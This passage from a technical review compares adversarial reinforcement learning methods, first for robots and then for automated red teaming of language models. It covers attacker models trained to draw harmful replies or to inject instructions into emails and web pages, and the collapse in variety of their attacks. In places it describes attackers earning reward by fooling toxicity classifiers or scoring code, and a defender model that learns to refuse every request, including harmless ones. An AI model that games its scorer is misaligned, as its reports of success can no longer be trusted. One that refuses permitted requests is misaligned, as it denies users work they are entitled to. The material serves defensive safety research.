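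Force-Curriculum is a more informative control because it shares QARL's schedule. It was 14.7% below SAC in performance and 3.3% below it in robustness, so gradually increasing difficulty was evidently not enough. One possible explanation is that QARL's protagonist meets full-strength pushes in many directions from the start, while Force-Curriculum's protagonist meets only weak pushes at first. Training against constant random forces of full strength would test this, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

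### The limit on force

A hard limit on force in all these experiments keeps the pushes physically possible at any temperature, just as the set $S$ keeps perturbed images valid. The limit for images follows from how much a picture can change before its label becomes doubtful, whereas Reddi and colleagues chose limits for robots that made the adversary challenging without destroying the protagonist's policy. The maximum was 0.0005 for a two-link arm that is very sensitive to disturbance, 1 for the walker and 600 for the wind in the maze.

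The force limit therefore sets both the fidelity of the disturbances and the difficulty of the task. In PAIRED, the designer's reward is regret, which gives no credit for an impossible maze. The adversary's reward here has no equivalent, so if the force limit is high enough to make the task impossible, the adversary is rewarded for making it so. The limit also doesn't guarantee that the pushes resemble errors in the simulator. The evidence that they do comes from the tests with changed mass and friction, which also take place in simulation.

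Lee and Lee charge the adversary for force as well. Their adversary maximises the ratio of the robot's accumulated cost, $J_1$, to the accumulated squared size of the disturbance, $J_2$, by following the gradient

$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1} - \frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}.$$

A push with 10% more squared force benefits the adversary only if it raises the cost by more than 10%. Unmodified, the ratio of cost to squared force would grow without limit as the pushes shrink to zero, because even an undisturbed robot has some cost. The implementation avoids this by adding 1 to each denominator. On a double pendulum, the method had the lowest cost at every force tested, including one above the training limit. Its advantage was smaller on a single pendulum. The method has no entropy term, and the adversary always makes the same push in the same state.

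### Later tests of the curriculum

The most direct check on QARL weakens the case for it. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used QARL's public code to rerun QARL and RARL on four tasks, with five training runs each. The table gives returns against a new adversary trained after the protagonist was frozen, the same kind of test that Reddi and colleagues used.

| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|
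| Swing up a pole, sparse reward | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 |
| Walker | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 |
| Cheetah | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 |

Wu and colleagues label the spreads as standard errors, but they are probably standard deviations, because the pole task's returns cannot be negative and the standard error of non-negative numbers cannot exceed their mean. Either way, QARL and RARL differ by less than the uncertainty on every task. QARL's large advantage on the pole task, 203 against 47 in the original test, has disappeared. However, five runs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Their table also leaves out tests with changed physics, where QARL's original advantage was greatest.

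UACER keeps QARL's curriculum and changes how both players estimate future returns. Each player averages the estimates of several networks and adds a bonus where they disagree. This bonus shrinks during training. The large gain suggests that errors in these estimates limited QARL's performance more than the adversary's temperature did.

*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the curriculum to a four-legged robot that must avoid an obstacle moved by the adversary. The adversary's entropy fell gradually as intended, and the robot succeeded more often during training than the one trained with RARL. However, each robot faced its own adversary, and a deliberately random obstacle is easier to avoid, so the training curves alone do not show that the robot is more robust.

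Variety can also come from using several adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of them and updates only those that currently do the most damage. Updating the whole group gave poor results, even against the worst adversary in that group.

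## Test prompts against a fixed language model

In automated red teaming, one language model, the attacker, writes test prompts to make another, the target, give harmful replies. If the target is fixed, only the adversary's half of the min-max game remains. A robot that learns to withstand one push makes its adversary look for another, but a fixed target puts no such pressure on the attacker. The covariance account predicts that collapse is most persistent in this case.

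### The KL penalty

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The attacker, also a copy of Gopher, wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier estimated the probability $r$ that each answer was offensive. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had already drawn offensive answers, then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward $-\log(1-r)$. To keep it from collapsing onto a single question, they added a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned attacker, with weight $\alpha$ on the penalty and $1-\alpha$ on the reinforcement-learning loss.

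The table shows the effect of lowering $\alpha$. Self-BLEU measures how much of each question's wording recurs in the others, so a lower score means more variety.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Entropy of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42.3 | 9.20 |
| Fine-tuned attacker | 8.7% | 49.8 | 8.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 8.92 |
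| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 7.63 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 6.81 |
| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 9.25 |

At $\alpha = 0.4$ the attacker was about as effective and as varied as the human testers. At $\alpha = 0.3$ it succeeded three times as often, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the variety of its questions fell from the equivalent of about 7,500 equally common three-word sequences to about 900.

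The exponential form helps explain why such a small change in $\alpha$ mattered so much. The penalty's weight relative to the reward, $\lambda = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, falls only from 0.67 to 0.43. But with this reward, the best attacker multiplies a question's original probability by $(1-r)^{-1/\lambda}$ before normalisation. For a question whose replies always score 99%, that factor rises from 1,000 to about 46,000. The calculation assumes that the penalty is a sum over the words of the question and that training reaches the optimum.

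*DiveR-CT* (2024) describes reduced variety as a common result of training attackers with a KL penalty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, point out that a stronger penalty holds the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at red teaming. They tried several penalty weights, and none gave both a high success rate and varied prompts.

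### Entropy bonus and novelty rewards

Hong and colleagues therefore added two kinds of reward. Let $z$ be the text that sets the attacker $\pi$ going, $x$ the prompt it writes, $y$ the target's reply and $R(y)$ the probability, according to a classifier, that the reply is toxic. The attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid z)\big) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x\mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

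The third term is the usual entropy bonus, and the $B_i$ are novelty rewards, which are higher for prompts that differ from the attacker's earlier ones.

The KL weight $\beta$ was 0.001 and the entropy weight $\lambda_E$ was 0.01. Under the earlier formula for combining the two terms, these weights raise the reference probability to the power $1/11$. If one prompt is ten billion times less probable than another under the reference, this term therefore reduces its relative probability by a factor of only about eight. Hong and colleagues accept that the entropy bonus lets the attacker move away from the reference, because the attacker can then become better at red teaming than the reference. But with these weights, the KL penalty does little to keep the prompts natural.

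The novelty rewards compare $x$ with the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all prompts the attacker has written so far in training. One is minus the Self-BLEU score and measures wording. The other measures meaning, using an embedding $\phi$:

$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big).$$

Hong and colleagues print a sum here, but they also describe the reward as bounded, which implies an average.

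Unlike entropy, novelty depends on the past. An attacker that chooses uniformly at random among the same 50 prompts throughout training keeps an entropy of $\log 50 \approx 3.9$, even after it has tried them all. A novelty reward shrinks as prompts are repeated, so the score of the attacker's favourite prompt falls even though the target never changes, much as it would if the target were learning.

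The reward for meaning, however, reacts slowly to repetition. If the attacker has written 10,000 unrelated prompts and then writes a new one 100 times, the average similarity is still only about 0.01, a negligible penalty when the reward for a success can be as high as 1. Self-BLEU, by contrast, treats an exact copy as fully repeated the first time it appears.

This difference may explain some of the results of the ablation, in which Hong and colleagues added the terms separately. The attacker, a GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, had to extend the openings of film reviews so that another GPT-2 would continue them with toxic text.

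- The entropy bonus alone slightly improved success and variety of meaning, but did not affect variety of wording.
- The Self-BLEU reward improved variety of both wording and meaning.
- All three terms together gave the most variety, with about the same success rate.
- Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 without novelty rewards increased variety, but by much less.

Entropy weights below 1.0 all gave similar results, but a weight of 1.0 lowered the success rate considerably. That is plausible if the bonus is an average over tokens. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so the entropy per token can reach 10.8, and at a weight of 1.0 the bonus could far exceed the maximum toxicity score.

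The evaluation somewhat favours the novelty rewards because it measures variety by Self-BLEU and embedding distance, and the attacker was trained to improve the same kinds of quantity. This bias does not affect the success rates. Against two instruction-following targets, the attacker with novelty rewards succeeded more often than the other attackers, which suggests that it found weaknesses they had missed. A rival method rewarded variety in the target's replies instead, and tended to produce varied replies to nearly identical prompts.

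### Many wordings of one idea

The weak effect of the entropy bonus follows from what it measures. Suppose each prompt $x$ expresses exactly one idea $c$. The entropy of the prompts then splits into two parts:

$$H(x) = H(c) + H(x\mid c).$$

The entropy of the attacker's prompts is the entropy of its choice of idea plus the entropy of the wording given that idea. A 20-token prompt with an average entropy of 1 nat per token has a total entropy of 20 nats, of which an even choice among ten ideas contributes only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. An attacker that abandons nine of the ten ideas can make up the lost entropy by adding about 0.12 nats of variation per token. It then receives the same entropy bonus, and rewording a proven idea is less risky than trying a new one.

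In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on more recent models. They trained three copies of the open model Qwen2.5-14B against a fixed GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. In their learning method, GRPO, the attacker writes a group of prompts for each harmful goal. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each prompt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

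One copy had no entropy control. Another had a bonus that switched on only when the average token entropy fell below 2.0, much like the entropy floor of Bose and colleagues. The bonus grew stronger when the attacker's rewards were low, and it applied only to the first five tokens, where Bullwinkel and colleagues expected the attacker to settle on a strategy. The remaining copy used OPEFO, which rescales the updates so that those raising entropy balance those lowering it.

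| Entropy control | Final token entropy | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Adaptive bonus | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus raised token entropy by 57% but distance in meaning by only 13%, and it lowered success by ten points. In the samples Bullwinkel and colleagues read, attackers without the bonus nearly always framed their requests in the same way. With the bonus, the wording varied more, but the set of strategies was still narrow. The bonus was also hard to tune. A maximum weight of 0.1 kept entropy moderate, while 0.15 made it explode and the prompts became incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a remedy probably has to reward new strategies, but they did not test one.

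Measures of wording can also miss the collapse. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 goals in every iteration. It was rewarded only for success, with a KL weight of 0.005 and no entropy or novelty term. Against a fixed target, the average distance in meaning between prompts for the same goal fell to 50% of its initial value by iteration 12 and was at 52% at iteration 24. The most common four-word opening appeared in 26% of prompts at the first iteration, 66% at the twelfth, and 80% to 92% over the last four. Yet a distance based on shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its initial value throughout. Prompts for the same goal shared few such sequences at any stage, so this measure was always close to its maximum.

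From iteration 19 to 24, prompts with the common opening succeeded 60% of the time and the others 47%. The attacker was abandoning prompts that still worked almost half the time. The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.005, was far too weak to preserve them, because at that weight the exponential form turns a lasting gap of 0.13 in expected reward into a factor of $e^{26}$ in probability.

In a parallel run where the target also learned, the attacker's prompts narrowed later than they did against the fixed target but ended up about as narrow. The timing therefore fits the covariance account but the final result does not, although Tava did only one run of each kind.

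### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, changed the way the attacker learns. They used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that trains a network to output each item with a probability proportional to its reward. The reward for a prompt $x$ was

$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log p_\psi(\text{toxic}\mid x,y)\big]\Big)\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

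where $p_\psi$ is a toxicity classifier and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the attacker before training. For $\gamma = 1$, sampling in proportion to $R$ gives exactly the exponential form for a KL penalty with $\lambda = \beta$. A larger $\gamma$ flattens the reference, as an added entropy bonus does. The distribution that the attacker aims at is therefore the familiar one, and the new part is how it gets there.

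The attacker learns by minimising

$$\left(\log \frac{Z_\theta\, p_\theta(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is its probability of writing $x$ and $Z_\theta$ is a learned estimate of the sum of all rewards. This loss is zero for every prompt only if the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Suppose a prompt should have a probability of 1% but has one in a million. The logarithm is then about −9.2, and the prompt gets a strong push upwards whenever it appears in a training batch.

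Training can often include prompts that the attacker rarely writes, because the loss is valid for prompts from any source. About half of the training prompts come from a buffer of earlier ones, and many of the rest come from sampling at a higher or lower temperature. Unlike the off-policy update of Bose and colleagues, this loss does not scale each prompt's contribution by its current probability, so it can make a prompt likely again after the attacker has nearly stopped writing it.

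The result still depends heavily on $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts that all score close to the maximum for toxicity. The logarithms of the prompts' reference terms are −83, −88 and −26, so the last prompt should be about $e^{57}$ times as probable as the first. Longer or more specific prompts tend to have low likelihoods, so the attacker would almost never generate them.

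Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They kept every first-stage prompt that exceeded thresholds for both toxicity and likelihood, then fine-tuned the original language model on these prompts, weighting them equally. This replaces the exponential weighting with two cut-offs. With the first stage alone, changing $\beta$ to improve either success or variety reduced the other, but after the second stage the attacker achieved both over a wide range of $\beta$. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second about two.

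The table shows results for attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and tested on other models without further training. Each figure is the percentage of prompts that drew a toxic reply, averaged over five runs. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, used here with a KL penalty, and the novelty method comes from Hong and colleagues.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
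|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |
| Entropy bonus and novelty rewards | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 66.6 |

The attacker trained with REINFORCE wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt worked on only one of the ten other models that Lee and colleagues tried. They attribute the collapse to reward maximisation, but the best attacker under a KL penalty would still vary its prompts unless one prompt's reward outweighed everything else. The weight of the penalty or the learning process must therefore also have contributed to the collapse.

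The novelty method's zeros also call for caution. REINFORCE's results show that the target was vulnerable, so the novelty rewards may have drowned out a success signal that was still rare. The GFlowNet also had an advantage unrelated to sampling, because its reward uses the logarithm of the classifier's score. A rise from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the logarithm but only 0.009 to the score itself, so the GFlowNet gets useful feedback long before its prompts succeed. Using the same reward for every method would separate the effect of sampling from the effect of the reward.

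Variety in the prompts helped when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2b-it, each to refuse one attacker's prompts. The copy trained on prompts from the two-stage GFlowNet was the most robust to the other reinforcement-learning attackers, and none of the other copies could withstand those prompts.

Transfer to other models does not always require varied strategies, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker with the same method that produced such narrow strategies, and it succeeded on 69% to 78% of one set of goals against three models it had not encountered before. This attacker still adapted its wording to each goal, whereas REINFORCE collapsed to a single text in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. One strategy may exploit a weakness that many models share, so a high transfer rate is poor evidence that an attacker has found many weaknesses.

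### Prompts and replies that fool the scorer

An attacker can also earn its reward with unnatural prompts that the classifier wrongly scores as successful, which Lee and colleagues warn is likely if $\beta$ is very small. Their reference term and likelihood threshold discourage such prompts, but they also penalise valid prompts that are unusual.

Other researchers check the text more directly. Perez and colleagues gave a reward of −3 to any output without a question mark. Hong and colleagues subtracted the probability, according to a separate classifier, that a prompt was gibberish. All their attackers satisfied this term easily, but the one with novelty rewards still sometimes succeeded with unfinished sentences. Bullwinkel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade each prompt from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the goal ($f$), use of the assigned strategy ($c$) and coherence ($h$), and computed

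$$\frac{f\,(c+h)}{200}.$$

A prompt that drifts from the goal scores zero, but an incoherent one can still score half the maximum if its other grades are perfect.

Fluency terms don't help when the prompt is natural and the classifier misjudges the reply. Hong and colleagues reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training. The four examples in their main text are harmless questions with polite, if sometimes absurd, replies, but the classifier gave those replies toxicity probabilities of 51% to 94%. Sixteen people who tried to provoke the same model in 100 attempts never got a score above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence for the strength of automated red teaming, but people looking for truly toxic replies would have had no reason to try harmless questions.

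This may also be why the novelty method found successful prompts against Llama-2-7b-chat in one study but none in the other, since Lee and colleagues used a different classifier, Llama Guard.

Measuring attack success with a different scorer from the one used in training gives some protection against quirks of the training judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this, using GPT-4.1 to compute rewards in training and a separate classifier to measure attack success. Tava used one classifier for both and had no human check, so some of the advantage of the common opening could come from the classifier's preferences rather than a weakness in the target.

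## Attackers trained together with the language models they attack

Training the target model alongside the attacker restores the full min-max game. The covariance account gives a reason to expect more varied attacks in this setting, because a target that is also being trained, called a defender, can learn to resist the prompts the attacker uses most. Researchers who have trained the two together disagree about whether this happens.

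### Self-play with one shared model

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a learning defender keeps the attacker varied. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless, and the defender answers the rewritten request. Each role first reasons in text hidden from the other. A separate classifier labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The method has no entropy term, but a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 keeps the model near its initial state.

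For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender, then had GPT-4o classify the attacks using a list of 35 tactics. The attacker trained alone used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for the self-play attacker. If this number is the exponential of the entropy, as the 86.3% figure suggests, the entropy over tactics was 0.64 and 1.53 respectively. Entropy over tactics measures variety in strategy, which token entropy mostly does not capture. Variety of meaning, measured by text embeddings, was also 17.8% higher in self-play.

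When the attacker was trained alone, its rewrites became less varied and less faithful to their seeds. The same few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, kept appearing even when the seed was about something else. The rewrites also became much less likely to keep the seed's label of harmful or harmless.

A learning defender did not by itself keep the attacks varied, however. When Liu and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning, self-play produced less varied attacks than any other setup, including the attacker trained alone. The comparison is also complicated by the shared model, because every update to the defender changes the attacker's parameters too. As one piece of evidence for novelty, they report that the original model's perplexity on the attacks rose from 8.62 for the attacker trained alone to 24.74 for self-play, but less natural text would also raise perplexity.

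The defender did gain from self-play. On one set of adversarial requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time before training, 51.4% after training on a fixed set of attacks and 27.2% after self-play. Self-play attacks differ from fixed ones in difficulty as well as variety, so this result doesn't show which of the two helped.

### The defender that refuses everything

A defender that loses only by giving a harmful answer can win by refusing every request. Liu and colleagues use this option to prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1 and some prompt draws one. The attacker could then send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. A defender that always refuses scores at least zero, so the first defender would gain by switching to refusal, which is impossible at an equilibrium. The result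 holds both for useful defenders and for one that refuses everything, and it does not require the attacker's prompts to be varied.

This failure occurred when Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, another adversarial training method, on Llama-3.1-8B. The training removed almost all harmful answers, but on a benchmark of harmless requests that look risky, the model went from answering 92.4% to answering 0.4%. After Self-RedTeam, it answered about 95%. Universal refusal would also stop the attacker from learning, because the update can't favour any attack over another when all of them score zero.

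The usual remedy is to reward the defender for completing harmless tasks. In the co-training method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, half of each defender batch consists of harmless requests. GPT-4.1 grades each answer from 0 to 10 for relevance ($a$) and detail ($d$), and the reward is

$$\frac{a\,d}{100}.$$

On harmful requests, which make up half the total, the defender scores 1 minus the attack's score. A defender that refuses everything scores about 1 on this half and about 0 on the harmless half, so it averages about 0.5. One that scores 0.9 on the harmful half and 0.8 on the harmless half averages 0.85.

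This reward has to be present from the start. The training method compares several answers to the same request, and if all of them are refusals that score zero, the update is zero. The reward can keep a defender from learning to refuse every request, but it does little to correct one that already does.

Self-RedTeam also rewards the attacker when the defender needlessly refuses a request. The attacker rewrites harmless seeds to look suspicious and scores if the defender refuses them. It gets a separate reward for keeping the seed's label, which discourages it from turning harmless seeds into harmful requests. Without hidden reasoning, the Llama defender answered only 52.8% of adversarially worded harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

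### Group-relative training

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the attacker and defender as separate models, alternating between them every ten steps. They say that their method "tends to collapse attack diversity" in co-training, but their only figures for attack diversity come from attackers trained against the fixed GPT-4.1, so their evidence about co-training is indirect. The best defender's rate of harmful answers fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreak prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that narrow attacks may explain the weaker result.

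Their attacker may also have been narrow before co-training began, because they first trained it alone. They did this because an untrained attacker rarely beats the defender and so has few successes to learn from.

The learning method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), helps explain why an attacker might narrow. An attack's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and a share $p$ of the group succeeds, the two possible advantages are

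$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

If one of 16 attacks succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87 and each failure −0.26. If 15 succeed, each success gets 0.26 and the single failure gets −3.87. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, which helps an attacker that is just beginning to find weaknesses. But the formula depends only on the number of successes, so fifteen copies of one successful attack get the same advantages as fifteen different ones.

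The advantages in a group sum to zero, so a small average advantage for a dominant style means a much larger average penalty for all other attacks. If a style makes up 85% of the attacks and has an average advantage of 0.03, the remaining 15% must average −0.17.

### Three co-trained runs

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the variety of attacks throughout co-training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, trained by GRPO, and the defender was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. As in Tava's fixed-target run, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals per iteration and earned a reward only for successful attacks. After every second iteration, the defender trained on pairs of replies. It learned to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given and, on harmless requests, a normal answer to a refusal.

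Tava measured variety on 26 other goals, with eight attacks for each. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average embedding distance between the attacks for goal $b$ after $u$ attacker updates. The retained spread is

$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)},$$

so it starts at 1 and falls as attacks on the same goal become more alike.

After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three runs had retained spreads of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of goals for which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. The KL penalty, again with a weight of 0.005, did not prevent the narrowing.

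The spread declined unevenly. In one run it rose to 1.41 after the first update, and in another it rose to 1.66 after the second. The spread first fell below 0.75 at updates 10 to 12, but did not stay clearly below that level until updates 20 to 22. Anyone who stopped after a few updates could have concluded that co-training makes attacks more varied.

Part of the decline occurs because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Attack length increased in every run and about doubled in two of them. Comparing attacks of similar length gives final values of 0.68 to 0.72.

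A count of strategies would have missed part of the loss of diversity. In one run, a single family of strategies accounted for 79% of successful attacks at the end. In another, four families each accounted for between 17% and 32%, but the spread of attacks fell just as far because attacks within each family had become more alike.

Tava stopped after seeing that all three runs had fallen below 0.75, so the uncertainty intervals are somewhat optimistic. The study shows that an attacker can narrow while the defender is learning, but it doesn't show whether the defender slowed the narrowing, because there was no fixed-defender run for comparison.

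### Frozen and learning defenders compared

Tava made that comparison in the second study, which had one run for each of three conditions. In the fixed-target run already described, the defender never changed. In another run it learned as before, and in the third it learned while the attacker had half the usual learning rate. The runs otherwise used the same settings, including the random seed. The table gives the retained spread and the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the original defender.

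| Condition | Spread, iteration 12 | Spread, iteration 24 | First below 0.75 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | Iteration 10 | 61% | 67% |
| Learning defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | Iteration 16 | 50% | 84% |
| Learning defender, slower attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 | Iteration 19 | 16% | 53% |

At iteration 12, a learning defender appeared to preserve most of the variety. By iteration 24, the difference between the frozen and learning defenders was 0.033, with a 95% interval that included zero. The order reversed in a fresh set of attacks at the end, with 0.562 for the frozen defender and 0.516 for the learning one. The slower attacker kept more variety but was less successful.

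The gap at iteration 12 is probably larger than usual. The three earlier runs with a learning defender had spreads of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at that point, all above 0.496, which supports a real delay, but well below 0.891. The spreads of the frozen and learning runs also differed by 0.16 at iteration 2, before the first defender update, although the two runs had identical settings until then.

### Six possible causes

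Tava considered six explanations for the narrowing. One was that a learning defender might block most attacks and leave only a few that work. But the attacker narrowed sooner in the run with a frozen defender, so narrowing doesn't require a learning defender.

The selection of training examples probably did not cause the collapse. Each attacker update used a random sample of at most 512 of the roughly 1,170 to 1,490 attacks with a non-zero advantage. The spread of the selected attacks was 98% to 101% of the spread of all valid attacks.

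A few very large updates may have affected when the attacker lost its spread, but they cannot be the main cause of the loss, because the slower attacker had none in its first 19 iterations and still lost about 30% of its spread. The frozen-defender run had the largest early jump, with an average divergence from the original attacker of 2,562 at iteration 2, compared with 390 in the learning-defender run. Some of the difference at iteration 12 may therefore be due to these jumps and not to the defenders.

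Part of the decline comes from how spread was measured. Adjusting for length raises the final spreads to 0.57 for the frozen defender, 0.68 for the learning defender and 0.84 for the slower attacker. Tava used only one embedding model, so another might give different values.

The remaining explanations apply together. Some attacks succeed more often than others, and the reward makes those attacks more common. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. Attacks with the most common opening usually succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the rest. In all 72 updates of the first study, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so training on success favoured a narrower set.

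The last step lacks direct evidence, because Tava did not measure whether an update made particular attacks more probable. In the first study, a family's over-representation among successful attacks hardly predicted its growth in the next iteration, with rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. In the second study, the correlations were higher, at 0.30 to 0.65. A common style may also succeed more often partly because the attacker has practised it more.

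### Why the results differ

The strength of the defender may explain much of the disagreement. Tava's defender took about 12 optimisation steps for every 128 by the attacker. By the end, the learning defender was no harder to attack than the frozen one. Over the last four iterations, 57% to 65% of training attacks succeeded against the learning defender, compared with 51% to 67% against the frozen one.

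Under the covariance account, entropy should recover only if the attacker's most frequent prompts begin to score worse than the others. That did not happen in Tava's run, where late in training attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time against the current defender, compared with 52% for other attacks. In Self-RedTeam, the defender learned to avoid nearly all harmful answers and the attacker's success rate fell. The two results are compatible if a learning defender preserves variety in the attacks only when it learns fast enough to make the attacker's most frequent prompts score worse than the others.

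This explanation is untested. Self-RedTeam also differs from Tava's set-up in its shared parameters, hidden reasoning, harmless seeds, learning algorithm and KL weight. Its training lasted 200 steps. Tava's attackers narrowed late, so longer self-play might have ended differently. Varying the number of defender steps in Tava's set-up, with several random seeds, would directly test the effect of defender strength.

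### Many different defenders

A single defender, even one that learns, can always have one weakness that is easier to exploit than any other. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker that faces many defenders. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, placing instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its task.

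Each round of training has the following steps:

1. Draw a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where it may insert text.
2. Let the attacker try out drafts on that defender and submit a final attack.
3. Check the attack with code and language-model judges, and give it zero reward if it breaks the rules.
4. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
5. Reward the attacker for a valid success and the defender for resisting and completing its original task, then update both.

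The reward for the original task serves the same purpose as the harmless requests in the other methods, because a defender that abandons every task receives none of that reward.

In preliminary experiments with one defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained without a learning defender were also more prone to collapse. Adding many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, pushed the attacker to find each one's weakness. In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, the attacker adapted its approach to each one even though none of them were learning, and attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight.

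Suppose there are three defenders, each with a different weakness. An attack aimed at one defender's weakness works 90% of the time on that defender and 5% of the time on the others, while a general attack works 50% of the time on all three. If the attacker can't tell which defender it faces, a specialised attack averages 33%, so the attacker collapses onto the general one. If it can test drafts first, it can identify the defender and succeed 90% of the time by using a different attack for each. But if the general attack works 95% of the time, the attacker should use it everywhere, however many defenders there are. A variety of defenders therefore helps only if no single attack works well on all of them, which is why they need different strengths.

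In the example, the attacker still uses only one attack against each defender, so its entropy for any one defender is zero, although its entropy pooled across defenders is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. Training on the pooled attacks exposes a model to all three, but training only on the attacks aimed at that model exposes it to one.

Wallace and colleagues base the claim that variety improved on their preliminary experiments, the transfer test and reading the attacks. They give no numerical measure of variety and do not compare one defender with many using the same amount of compute. They provide some evidence against cycling. When they matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training, later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones. An attacker that had merely switched between old strategies would have become worse against some of them.

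The checks do not remove every invalid attack. In one example, the defender's instructions prohibited certain symbols, and a request to reply in Chinese made the scoring code report a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6, and all the robustness figures come from the company itself. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded in a set of scenarios from a public competition. On the human-written attacks from that competition, OpenAI reports 100% robustness after correcting one grading error. On a difficult category of attacks generated by GPT-Red, robustness was 95.9%, up from 5.2% for the earlier GPT-5.1. Robustness ranged from just above 50% to 89% in tests on held-out attacks, datasets and domains. GPT-Red generated both the training attacks and many of the test attacks,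 so the human-written set is the better test for weaknesses that GPT-Red might miss. None of these results isolates the effect of training against varied defenders, because the models also differ in many other ways.

### What an entropy term could add

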